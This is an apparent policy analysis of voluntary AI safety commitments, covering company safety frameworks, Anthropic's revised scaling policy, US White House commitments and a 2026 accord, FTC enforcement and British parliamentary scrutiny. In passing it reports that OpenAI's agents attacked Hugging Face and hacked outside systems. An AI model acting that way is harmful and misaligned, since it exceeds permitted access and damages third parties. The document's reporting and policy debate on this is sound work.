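Stelling and colleagues measured the frameworks against an ambitious standard borrowed from older industries, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. They graded what companies had written down, so a company with careful internal practices but a thin document would score badly. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in their study, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

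It is even harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing those results. An earlier draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, omitted them. Outsiders have no independent audit to rely on for most companies.

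The frameworks have since gained some legal weight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for them, and a California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish them and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. What counts as a violation is still unclear. Legislation in both places now depends on documents whose contents the companies largely decide.

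### How Anthropic changed its promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough, which is close to what all the Seoul signatories had promised.

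Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest protections against catastrophic risk are in the second group, and the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

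Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had been slow to act on safety, and that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the security needed at higher levels against the most capable state hackers.

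Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models can make such a case, and it would wait until it could do the same. Anthropic decides for itself whether either situation has arisen, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

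How much changed is disputed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. The pledge had always been conditional, but many people thought it was firm and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund first disliked the revision but came round to it because they thought an honest statement was better than a commitment the company would not keep. They also welcomed the new risk reports, due every three to six months, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. They worried most that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They too complained that Anthropic would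 be "grading its own homework", nearly the words Bryant had used in the Commons.

Anthropic made the change without asking any government's permission. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for it propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July 2026.

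It is unclear whether Anthropic broke the commitments it made at Seoul. Its policy that it might release a risky model because competitors would do the same is hard to reconcile with the undertaking not to deploy such a model "at all". But the commitments allowed companies to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, and Anthropic did so at length. Bhatti had told the Commons in May 2024 that the undertaking was what companies would do in "the most extreme circumstances", and neither the commitments nor Anthropic's policy required anyone to tell the House that Anthropic had since qualified it. If members had read the draft before ministers endorsed it, they could have asked ministers to report any such change to Parliament.

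## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

The American government began collecting promises from AI developers ten months before the Seoul summit. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, including Cohere, IBM and NVIDIA, and Apple followed in July 2024. Donald Trump's White House produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The two administrations disagreed about how far to regulate AI, but neither gave Congress a formal role in writing the promises.

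### Eight promises and how well companies kept them

The 2023 text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contained eight commitments. The companies promised to test their models with outside experts before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They would share information about managing risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, from theft. They would let outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop watermarks or similar ways to show that AI had made a picture or recording, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They would also research AI's risks to society and build systems that help with problems such as disease and climate change.

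The commitments that concerned particular models covered only generative models more powerful than any then available. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the arrangement depended on lawmakers eventually acting. Biden's administration called on them to act, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed.

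*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored zero on that commitment. It might have had good security reasons for not publishing. Still, the public could not have told such a company from one that had done nothing, and neither could Congress unless it asked. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish verifiable accounts of how they meet their promises. The average score isn't comparable with the 18% median for the Seoul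 frameworks, because Stelling and colleagues graded those against a stricter standard.

### Government testing before release

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive their major new models before and after release, research risks and safeguards with the companies, and suggest safety improvements. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

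The institute announced the agreements in a press release that summarised the terms but did not include the texts. The British government published memoranda, but they contain little about testing. A member of Congress who relied on the American press release would not have known how many days the institute had access to a model, or whether a company could release it over the institute's objections. It is unclear whether any committee received the agreements in confidence.

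Trump went further on 2 June 2026, when he signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), called the order an apparent reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. The order suggests that companies share their latest models with the federal government for 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Trump signed it in private and without notice, after internal resistance.

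Companies and the government still needed a framework for how the reviews would work, and three months later the public had not seen it. On 9 September advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release it. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation as *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), supported safe innovation but objected to a confidential process. The government could publish the procedure, including who conducts a review and what happens if they find a danger, while keeping the results secret, since those of a hacking test might help an attacker. There is no known record of a congressional committee receiving the framework.

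The order may also have made legislation harder. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Semafor that before Trump signed it, "we were willing to talk." Sam Altman was on Capitol Hill the day after the signing promoting OpenAI's proposals, which included mandatory reviews. He thought policymakers could reconcile the proposals with the order. Others in the industry wanted Congress to override state AI laws and were disappointed that the order had not achieved more.

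### What six companies signed in September 2026

The accord came out of a White House lunch on 29 September. The New Indian Express, in *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, counted 31 guests. Trump signed the text with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had been among the first seven to join the 2023 commitments. Of the six companies that signed the accord, only xAI had not joined them.

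The text fills one page, with a second for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social media platform, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

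1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
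3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Over time, according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies commit to the controls whether or not a law requires them.

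The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises and no deadline for keeping them. It also leaves its central terms undefined, so a company could call almost any set of controls "robust". Business Standard pointed out that the accord does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method. The accord also has no standard for auditor independence, so an evaluator that depended on one developer for most of its income might qualify.

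The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about how a company should supervise itself. The companies promised outside testing of their models in 2023, while in 2026 they promised outside scrutiny of their own safeguards, with a board committee responsible for the response. But the accord leaves out the public reports on models and the protection of model weights that companies promised in 2023. Under its four layers, reports go to the company's board, and nobody has to send them to the government, Congress or the public. All six companies had also accepted the Seoul commitments, which included risk thresholds and a promise not to deploy a model that could not be made safe enough, but the accord has no equivalent of either.

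Trump signed the accord, but it is closer to a voluntary commitment than to the British memoranda because the companies make all the promises. His signature matters mainly as an endorsement. If a company's auditor later reports serious failures, the text does not require the president to act, but he will have told the public that these safeguards were adequate.

Crowell & Moring also noted that the text covers companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them. This is a far larger group than the six signatories, and it is unclear whether the others will follow the accord. The firm added that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A committee that saw the draft could have asked the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, what the companies could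 safely discuss.

### If a company breaks its word

When reporters asked Trump whether the accord was binding, he called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). The accord contains no such consequences, but a much older law might provide some.

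Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Since the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has used this section against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. Many had no legal duty to publish a policy, but once they did, they could not mislead customers about it. The same reasoning could apply to a voluntary promise about AI safety.

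Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. If a developer tells its customers that an independent auditor has checked its safeguards when it has not hired one, the statement is specific and false, and a hospital or bank might well choose the developer's model because of it. The FTC would not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone.

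Most of the accord would be much harder to enforce this way. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The accord sets no deadline for appointing an auditor, so a company without one a year from now could say it is still choosing. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, and customers could not then claim that they still relied on it. If members of Congress had seen the draft, they could have asked for a date for each company to appoint its auditor. This would have been a small burden on the companies and given the FTC something to check.

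The penalties are also weak at first. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under Section 5. It usually obtains an order forbidding the company to repeat the conduct, and can seek fines if the company violates the order. Since the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency also can't use one of its main legal powers to recover customers' money in court. A fine can come years after the order. The FTC finalised an order against Facebook over deceptive privacy claims in 2012, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

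The people harmed by an AI system are not always its customers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the damage did not result from Hugging Face relying on a promise by OpenAI. The FTC could call such conduct unfair instead of deceptive, which does not require a broken promise. It would then have to show that the conduct caused substantial harm, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and that the conduct's benefits did not outweigh it.

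Only the FTC can bring a case under Section 5, although states have similar laws. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, a group that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. The FTC can still act, and Crowell & Moring list it among the bodies that are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. But Ferguson's role in running the president's AI policy might make him hesitate to accuse a signatory of breaking an accord that the president signed.

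### The argument over self-policing

The administration's best argument for the accord is speed. CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the accord did not need new legislation or an international agreement "that could take years". Johnson made a similar point about Congress, saying that groups in both chambers had published principles for AI in 2024 and that much of their work was already obsolete. Companies can apply a one-page text at once and improve it as they learn, which avoids that difficulty.

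Trump also argues that existing law already covers serious wrongdoing. "We automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that," he told reporters, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He sees AI as a race with China with no second place. Johnson likewise said that Congress should not "hyper-regulate" the industry because the United States would then lose that race. Vice President JD Vance preferred working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

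Some of the evidence supports them. On 28 September, the day before the lunch, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model because it had failed to meet the company's safety standards in internal tests. No federal law required the cancellation. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that internal controls and several layers of review should give people more confidence in the technology. A company that follows the accord carefully would probably be safer than one that does not.

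Critics doubt that companies will keep making such decisions when they become expensive. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, asked whether companies approaching the largest stock market listings in history would put safety before shareholders' profits. His colleague Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". They could cite OpenAI as evidence. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* reported while the lunch guests were in Washington that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it, so the accord gives the team a route to the board. That might have helped at OpenAI, but the board also answers to shareholders.

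Even the accord's supporters disagreed about what it had achieved. Basu reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as already a success. The remark about codifying the steps later is compatible with both views. Under either view, the administration could have kept the accord voluntary and still deposited the draft with the relevant committees for a week before adoption. It is harder to say whether the companies would have signed after a week of public argument, and the lunch suggests that Trump valued having them all in one room.

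### What Congress saw, and what it did

Johnson had spent weeks urging Trump to hold the meeting, and afterwards he described the accord to reporters outside the White House. He told them that "we have just formally signed a new document" and that they would see it later that day, according to his office's transcript, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). Semafor still described the text as unreleased at 4.34 that afternoon, but by 6.38 Roll Call was quoting from it in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

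Members who were not at the lunch therefore seem to have received the text when the public did. There is no known record of a House or Senate committee seeing a draft. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, also spoke as if he had not read one, telling lawmakers that the meeting would be "an utter failure" unless participants began discussing real guardrails. Johnson may have seen the wording before the signing, but showing it to the Speaker does not amount to depositing it with Congress, since he cannot hold a hearing on it alone or speak for the opposition. The House was also in recess until early November, according to *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*, an AFP report in The Standard. The Case Act does not appear to require the administration to report the accord either, because it concerns agreements with foreign parties.

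On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. The bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call reported the exchange from the Senate floor, and Belmore (2026) gave the same account from Warner's office in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

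| | 2023 commitments | Order of June 2026 | Accord of September 2026 | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | No fixed period | 30 days, if the company agrees | None | At least 45 days |
| Who checks | Outside testers | Federal government | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | AI Safety Board |
| Reporting | Public reports on new models | Framework still unpublished on 9 September | To the company's own board | Incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent national security threat |
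| Legal force on companies | None | None | None | Enforceable standards |

Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". The complaint was reasonable, since the bill did not yet have a number and Warner wanted to pass it without a recorded vote. But the White House had just adopted the accord with less scrutiny than the bill received that afternoon. Cruz's objection does not show how many senators opposed the bill, because unanimous consent involves no count.

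The dispute also divided Republicans. Two weeks earlier John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had tried to advance a bill requiring developers to install an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it and proposed a committee to study the risks first, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). In an article published on the day of the accord, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing of models.

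Cruz said he was still working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, described proposals under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in government auditors. Companies could go to court if the government tried to block a model. The proposals would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. By the morning of 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the midterm elections on 3 November (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The accord therefore did not cause the breakdown, but it may have made the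 talks less urgent for Republicans, who could now point to promises from the companies.

Some House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). After Cruz's objection, Warner said he would keep pushing his bill but expected Congress to be away until after the elections. Schatz wanted the Senate to return early if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise to take up the issue between the elections and the start of the new Congress in January. The industry was preparing for Democrats to win control, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). Trump had suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI.

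Congress already has a bill before it, the FRONTIER Act, that Crowell & Moring describe as containing many of the accord's principles, including independent evaluation and strong corporate governance. Members could also call the six companies to a hearing and ask whom they have appointed as auditors. The administration has asked Congress to write the term "super intelligence" into law, and Trump ordered officials to draft a definition within 60 days. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around 1 February 2027, after the current Congress has ended.

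## The British dispute over sending non-binding instruments to Parliament

There is no public record of any legislature receiving a draft of the AI commitments described so far, and in Britain no rule required ministers to provide one. According to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure, the government does not have to notify Parliament of a non-binding instrument, and the House of Commons has no established route for debating one. Committees in both Houses have tried to change this since 2021. They have mostly asked for texts that ministers had already adopted, a smaller request than asking for drafts, but governments of both main parties have refused to accept a fixed rule.

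### What Ponsonby promised in 1924

Before 1924, a British government could ratify a treaty without Parliament officially knowing that it existed, according to *Parliamentary consent to treaty ratifications*, an article from the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. On 1 April 1924, Arthur Ponsonby, a Foreign Office minister in the first Labour government, promised the Commons that the government would lay each treaty before Parliament for 21 days after signing it. He also promised that ministers would find time for a debate if the opposition or another party formally asked for one.

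As well as treaties, Ponsonby wanted Parliament to supervise "agreements, commitments and undertakings by which the nation may be bound in certain circumstances" if they might involve serious international obligations, even where no signed and sealed document existed. Lord Lansley, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, read out the passage in a debate on 19 May 2022 (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

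It is unclear whether this promise covered non-binding texts. Ponsonby spoke of the nation being "bound" and of "obligations", and a minister could argue that a text disclaiming legal force neither binds the nation nor creates obligations. But an unsigned commitment is more likely to be political or moral than legal, so he probably had more than legal obligations in mind. The passage sets no deadline or procedure for this supervision and does not mention drafts. Even on a generous reading, Parliament would have learned of serious commitments only after ministers had made them.

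Lord Kerr of Kinlochard, formerly the most senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, said in the same debate that officials still followed the rule in his time there, though they sometimes disagreed about whether to put a particular agreement to Parliament, or whether security was a reason not to. His account carries weight because he had been responsible for operating the rule, but he gave no example of a non-treaty text that reached Parliament because of it.

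### How the CRaG Act works

The CRaG Act turned the practice of laying treaties into law and gave each House a vote. UK Parliament's *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* summarises the procedure, which has five steps:

1. After signing a treaty, ministers lay it before Parliament with an explanatory memorandum.
2. Each House has 21 sitting days, counting only days on which both Houses sit, to vote against ratification. A minister may extend this period.
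3. If neither House objects, the government may ratify the treaty.
4. If only the Lords objects, a minister may state that the government should ratify the treaty anyway, and it can then do so.
5. If the Commons objects, a minister may make a statement disagreeing, and the Commons then has another 21 sitting days to consider the treaty.

A minister may also ratify a treaty without laying it before Parliament first. The Commons could in theory delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against a treaty, but it has never done so, according to *Treaty scrutiny* (Goldsmith, 2025). Lord Goldsmith, a Labour peer and former attorney general, then chaired the House of Lords International Agreements Committee, which examines treaties and other agreements with foreign governments.

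The Commons' power is weaker than it looks because it needs time for a debate, which the government can refuse to provide. In 2025 the government refused the opposition's request for a debate on its agreement with Mauritius on the Chagos Islands. Lord Callanan, speaking for the Conservatives, complained about the refusal in a Lords debate on 16 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026). He asked whether the government still considered itself bound by the Ponsonby rule, and the minister did not answer yes or no.

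The CRaG Act does not cover non-binding instruments. It defines a treaty as a written agreement that is binding under international law, and its procedure applies before ratification, which non-binding instruments never go through. The Act also covers only agreements between states or with international organisations, so it would exclude the government's memoranda with AI companies even if they were binding. It has no equivalent of Ponsonby's statement about other commitments.

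Extending the Act to memoranda would not by itself let Parliament see them in draft, because ministers lay treaties after signing them. The 21 days would only be a period for comment on a memorandum, unless ministers agreed not to act on the text until the period had ended.

### Significant memoranda, but not all of them

Parliamentary committees have made four main requests about texts that the CRaG Act does not cover, or does not cover early enough.

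| Date | Committee | Request | Stage of the text | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Lords | Notify Parliament of significant memoranda and deposit them | Adopted | Ministers will decide case by case |
| September 2021 | Lords | Provide the final text of agreements other than trade deals before signing | Draft | Not suited to the UK's constitution |
| January 2024 | Commons | Publish non-binding instruments in a central repository | Adopted | Impractical and of little value |
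| September 2025 | Lords | Keep a registry of significant instruments and send their texts to Parliament | Adopted, on the most natural reading | Ministers will provide suitable information |

The dispute grew out of Brexit, which returned the negotiation of trade agreements to the UK government. Donaghy, a Labour peer who chaired two of the Lords' EU sub-committees, argued in *We must address the scrutiny gap in Brexit-related international agreements* that committees of both Houses should have early sight of non-binding arrangements connected with treaties. By September 2021, when it published *Working practices: one year on*, the Lords International Agreements Committee thought the government was starting to prefer memoranda to treaties.

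The committee accepted that it would be disproportionate for ministers to notify it of every memorandum. It asked for notification and deposit only if a text met at least one of five criteria: it was politically or economically important, imposed material obligations on people in the UK, had implications for human rights, was directly related to a treaty, or would lead to significant spending. Kerr said the committee wanted to leave out the letters and minutes that embassies and departments constantly exchange on matters such as the legal status of foreign troops during a particular exercise, some of which were so trivial that he had signed them off himself.

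The UK Government's *Government Response to the International Agreements Committee Working Practices Report*, published on 8 February 2022, rejected the request. Baroness Donaghy read parts of it to the Lords that May. The government did not routinely publish non-binding arrangements unless they raised "questions of public importance", which ministers decided case by case. Ministers also objected to the committee calling such texts "agreements", a word they thought better suited to treaties. UK Parliament's *Government transparency needed for effective parliamentary scrutiny of trade agreements* reports that the committee warned in a letter that scrutiny would in effect become optional without predictable criteria.

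Ministers then gave two different accounts of the Ponsonby rule. On 9 March 2022 Lord Grimstone, the trade minister, told the Lords that the CRaG Act had replaced the rule. The committee wrote to the Foreign Office to object. On 11 May the Foreign Office minister Amanda Milling replied, denying that there had ever been a convention under which governments "routinely" published non-binding arrangements or submitted them to Parliament.

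Kerr pointed out that nobody had claimed there was. The committee had asked for significant texts, so Milling's sentence was correct but did not answer the request. Her letter also said that the relevant factors would vary and might include human rights, but were not limited to them. Kerr said he was proud of his old department's drafting and asked the government to propose its own criteria if it disliked the committee's.

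Political importance is no harder to judge than public importance, which ministers already had to assess when deciding whether a text raised questions of that kind. The government could reasonably have worried about how to apply such a broad criterion, but the committee had offered to negotiate the wording. Published criteria would have let members argue that a particular memorandum met them.

The committee separately asked for Parliament to see drafts if a future government was willing to reform the law. Parliament would receive the final draft of every agreement other than trade deals before signature, so that members could raise significant problems while ministers could still change the text. For trade deals, the committee wanted a say in the negotiating objectives instead. It is unclear whether the request for drafts covered memoranda, because the committee used "agreements" for non-binding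 texts but made the request in a passage about reforming treaty law.

The government called the proposals unsuited to the UK's "constitutional settlement". Lord Hendy, a Labour peer, asked which constitutional principle they violated, since Britain has no written constitution. Parliament could have received a draft without gaining the power to reject it, so it is hard to see how the proposals would have taken treaty-making away from ministers. A practical objection about confidential negotiations would have been stronger.

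On the day of the May 2022 debate, the committee and Grimstone exchanged letters confirming a better arrangement for trade agreements. The committee receives information on the government's aims and on each round of talks. It then sees the signed text before the 21 days begin, which usually gives it three or four months for an inquiry. The arrangement shows that ministers can discuss live negotiations with a committee without a new law. But even this procedure, the fullest in Britain, does not give the committee a draft before signature.

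### Rwanda: first a memorandum, then a treaty

The government's plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda shows how the form of an agreement affects Parliament's ability to scrutinise it. The home secretary signed a memorandum with Rwanda in Kigali on 13 April 2022, and the government published it the next day. Under one of its articles, the memorandum was not binding in international law, so the CRaG Act did not apply. Baroness Hayter, who then chaired the Lords committee, had to use an urgent question to get a minister to answer for it on 25 April. Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, complained that the House could only ask a few supplementary questions about a major new policy.

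The memorandum plainly met the committee's criteria on human rights and political importance. The committee opened an inquiry on 19 May, but the government had already adopted the text and did not have to wait for the findings.

In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful because Rwanda was not a safe country for the people Britain wanted to send there. The following month the government signed a treaty with Rwanda that added protections for asylum seekers. Goldsmith later told the Lords that his committee had criticised the use of a memorandum and that the government "then reached a treaty". The ruling was probably the main reason the government moved from a memorandum to a treaty, but the committee had identified the problem before the court ruled.

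This time the CRaG Act applied, and both Houses had 21 sitting days to consider the treaty. In January 2024 the Lords voted against ratification, the only time they have done so, as Goldsmith records. Ministers could override that vote, and the government ratified the treaty in April. The central policy was the same as in 2022, but peers could now formally object and oblige ministers to respond. Parliament did not receive a draft in either case.

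Goldsmith said in March 2026 that research by the House of Commons Library had found that the Home Office often chose non-binding arrangements with other countries for expelling illegal migrants. In 2022, Lord Oates, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, told the Lords about an agreement with Zimbabwe on resuming the deportation of foreign offenders. To his knowledge, the government had never published it, whereas the Rwanda memorandum became public within a day.

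The committee has not always insisted on its procedures. It accepted that Britain's "one-in, one-out" migration agreement with France needed to take effect at once, before the committee had examined it. Ministers could have cited that case if they feared that a scrutiny rule would leave no room for emergencies.

### A repository, a registry and the government's reply

The Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity, proposed a central list before either committee requested one. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, it called for a register of all non-treaty arrangements concluded by British public authorities, with a public version that left out only classified ones. The register would have extended well beyond texts signed by ministers and could have included, for example, an arrangement between AISI and a foreign testing institute.

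In January 2024 the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee recommended a similar repository on GOV.UK for non-binding instruments that the UK agrees. The instruments would be published after adoption, so the proposal posed no risk to negotiations. The government rejected it on 18 April as "impractical" and likely to add little to existing arrangements, according to the committee's *Government rejects Committee’s calls for increased parliamentary scrutiny of treaties*. In May the committee wrote to Penny Mordaunt, the leader of the House, about a sifting committee for international agreements. The general election then ended the inquiry, according to the committee's record of its work.

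The Lords International Agreements Committee returned to the subject under the new Labour government in *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster*, published on 11 September 2025. According to wired-gov's summary of the report, the committee saw a trend towards using non-binding instruments for politically significant matters. It recommended a central registry of the significant instruments and wanted the government to send their texts to Parliament. The registry would be narrower than the Commons committee's repository because it would leave out minor texts. The Lords committee had made a very similar request for significant texts in 2021. Because a registry records instruments that already exist, the recommendation would not normally give Parliament a draft.

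The UK Government replied on 3 December 2025 in its *Gov Response to IAC's Report on Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster*. Several peers quoted from the response in the March 2026 debate, reporting that the government saw no strong case for fundamental reform and believed the CRaG Act struck a careful balance between ministers and Parliament. In the passages read out by Lord German, a Liberal Democrat, the government committed to treating a significant non-binding instrument "like all other significant policy commitments" and to giving Parliament "appropriate and timely information".

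This goes slightly further than the case-by-case answer of 2022, because it accepts that Parliament should be told about significant instruments. But ministers would still decide which instruments were significant and what information was appropriate. "Timely" could mean before adoption or several weeks after it. The passages German quoted contain no commitment to provide the text itself, which the committee had asked for.

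### The debate of March 2026

German told the Lords on 16 March that "information is not scrutiny". Members learn from a statement what ministers have decided, but scrutiny would let a committee take evidence, question ministers and report before the decision became hard to change. Lord Hannay, an independent member of the committee, asked only that ministers publish the criteria they used to choose between a treaty and a memorandum.

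Lord Fox, also a Liberal Democrat, cited an agreement with the United States on pharmaceutical policy. He said it had far-reaching effects on the National Health Service and had received no scrutiny "whatever", because it fell outside the CRaG Act. Goldsmith made a similar point about understandings with the United States on tariffs. These examples matter for AI because the government has also preferred non-binding texts for its technology agreements with the United States.

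Some speakers thought even a final draft would come too late. Lord Lilley, a Conservative, argued that once negotiators have settled a text, Parliament can only accept or reject it. He wanted members to examine the government's aims before talks began, and Kerr and Goldsmith saw merit in this. For a short memorandum, a committee might do best to receive a page on the government's aims at the start and the draft near the end, so that it could comment before the final week.

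Baroness Chapman of Darlington, a Foreign Office minister, defended non-binding instruments as "an incredibly useful diplomatic tool". She said they contain little that is contentious, citing examples such as statements about shared values, women's rights and working with indigenous people to save the rainforest. She argued that ministers should treat them like any other policy statement because they state existing policy. If an instrument raised questions of public importance, she said, the government might need to bring it to Parliament's attention, and it often did so through a written statement.

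Her description probably fits most of these texts, and Parliament would gain nothing from examining hundreds of them. It fits the important ones less well. The Rwanda memorandum, signed by the previous government, introduced a new and very controversial policy. Chapman herself accepted that non-binding instruments "can contain important policy content". A text may also turn a general policy into a specific promise to another government. For example, ministers who already had a policy of cooperating on AI safety would still be making a new decision if they agreed to share test results.

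Lord Johnson of Lainston, the Conservative who had succeeded Goldsmith as committee chair, asked how many non-binding agreements there were, what they covered and what effect they had had. Chapman could not tell him, and did not know how many she had signed herself in almost two years as a minister. She thought the government might have to decline to answer because finding out would take too long.

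This answer supports both sides of the argument about a registry. If no department can easily count these texts, assembling a complete list of past ones would be hard, as ministers said in 2024. But the answer weakens their claim that a repository would add little to existing arrangements. The government could avoid most of the work by listing only new instruments from a fixed date. It would also be easier to believe that the texts contain nothing new or contentious if ministers had a record of them.

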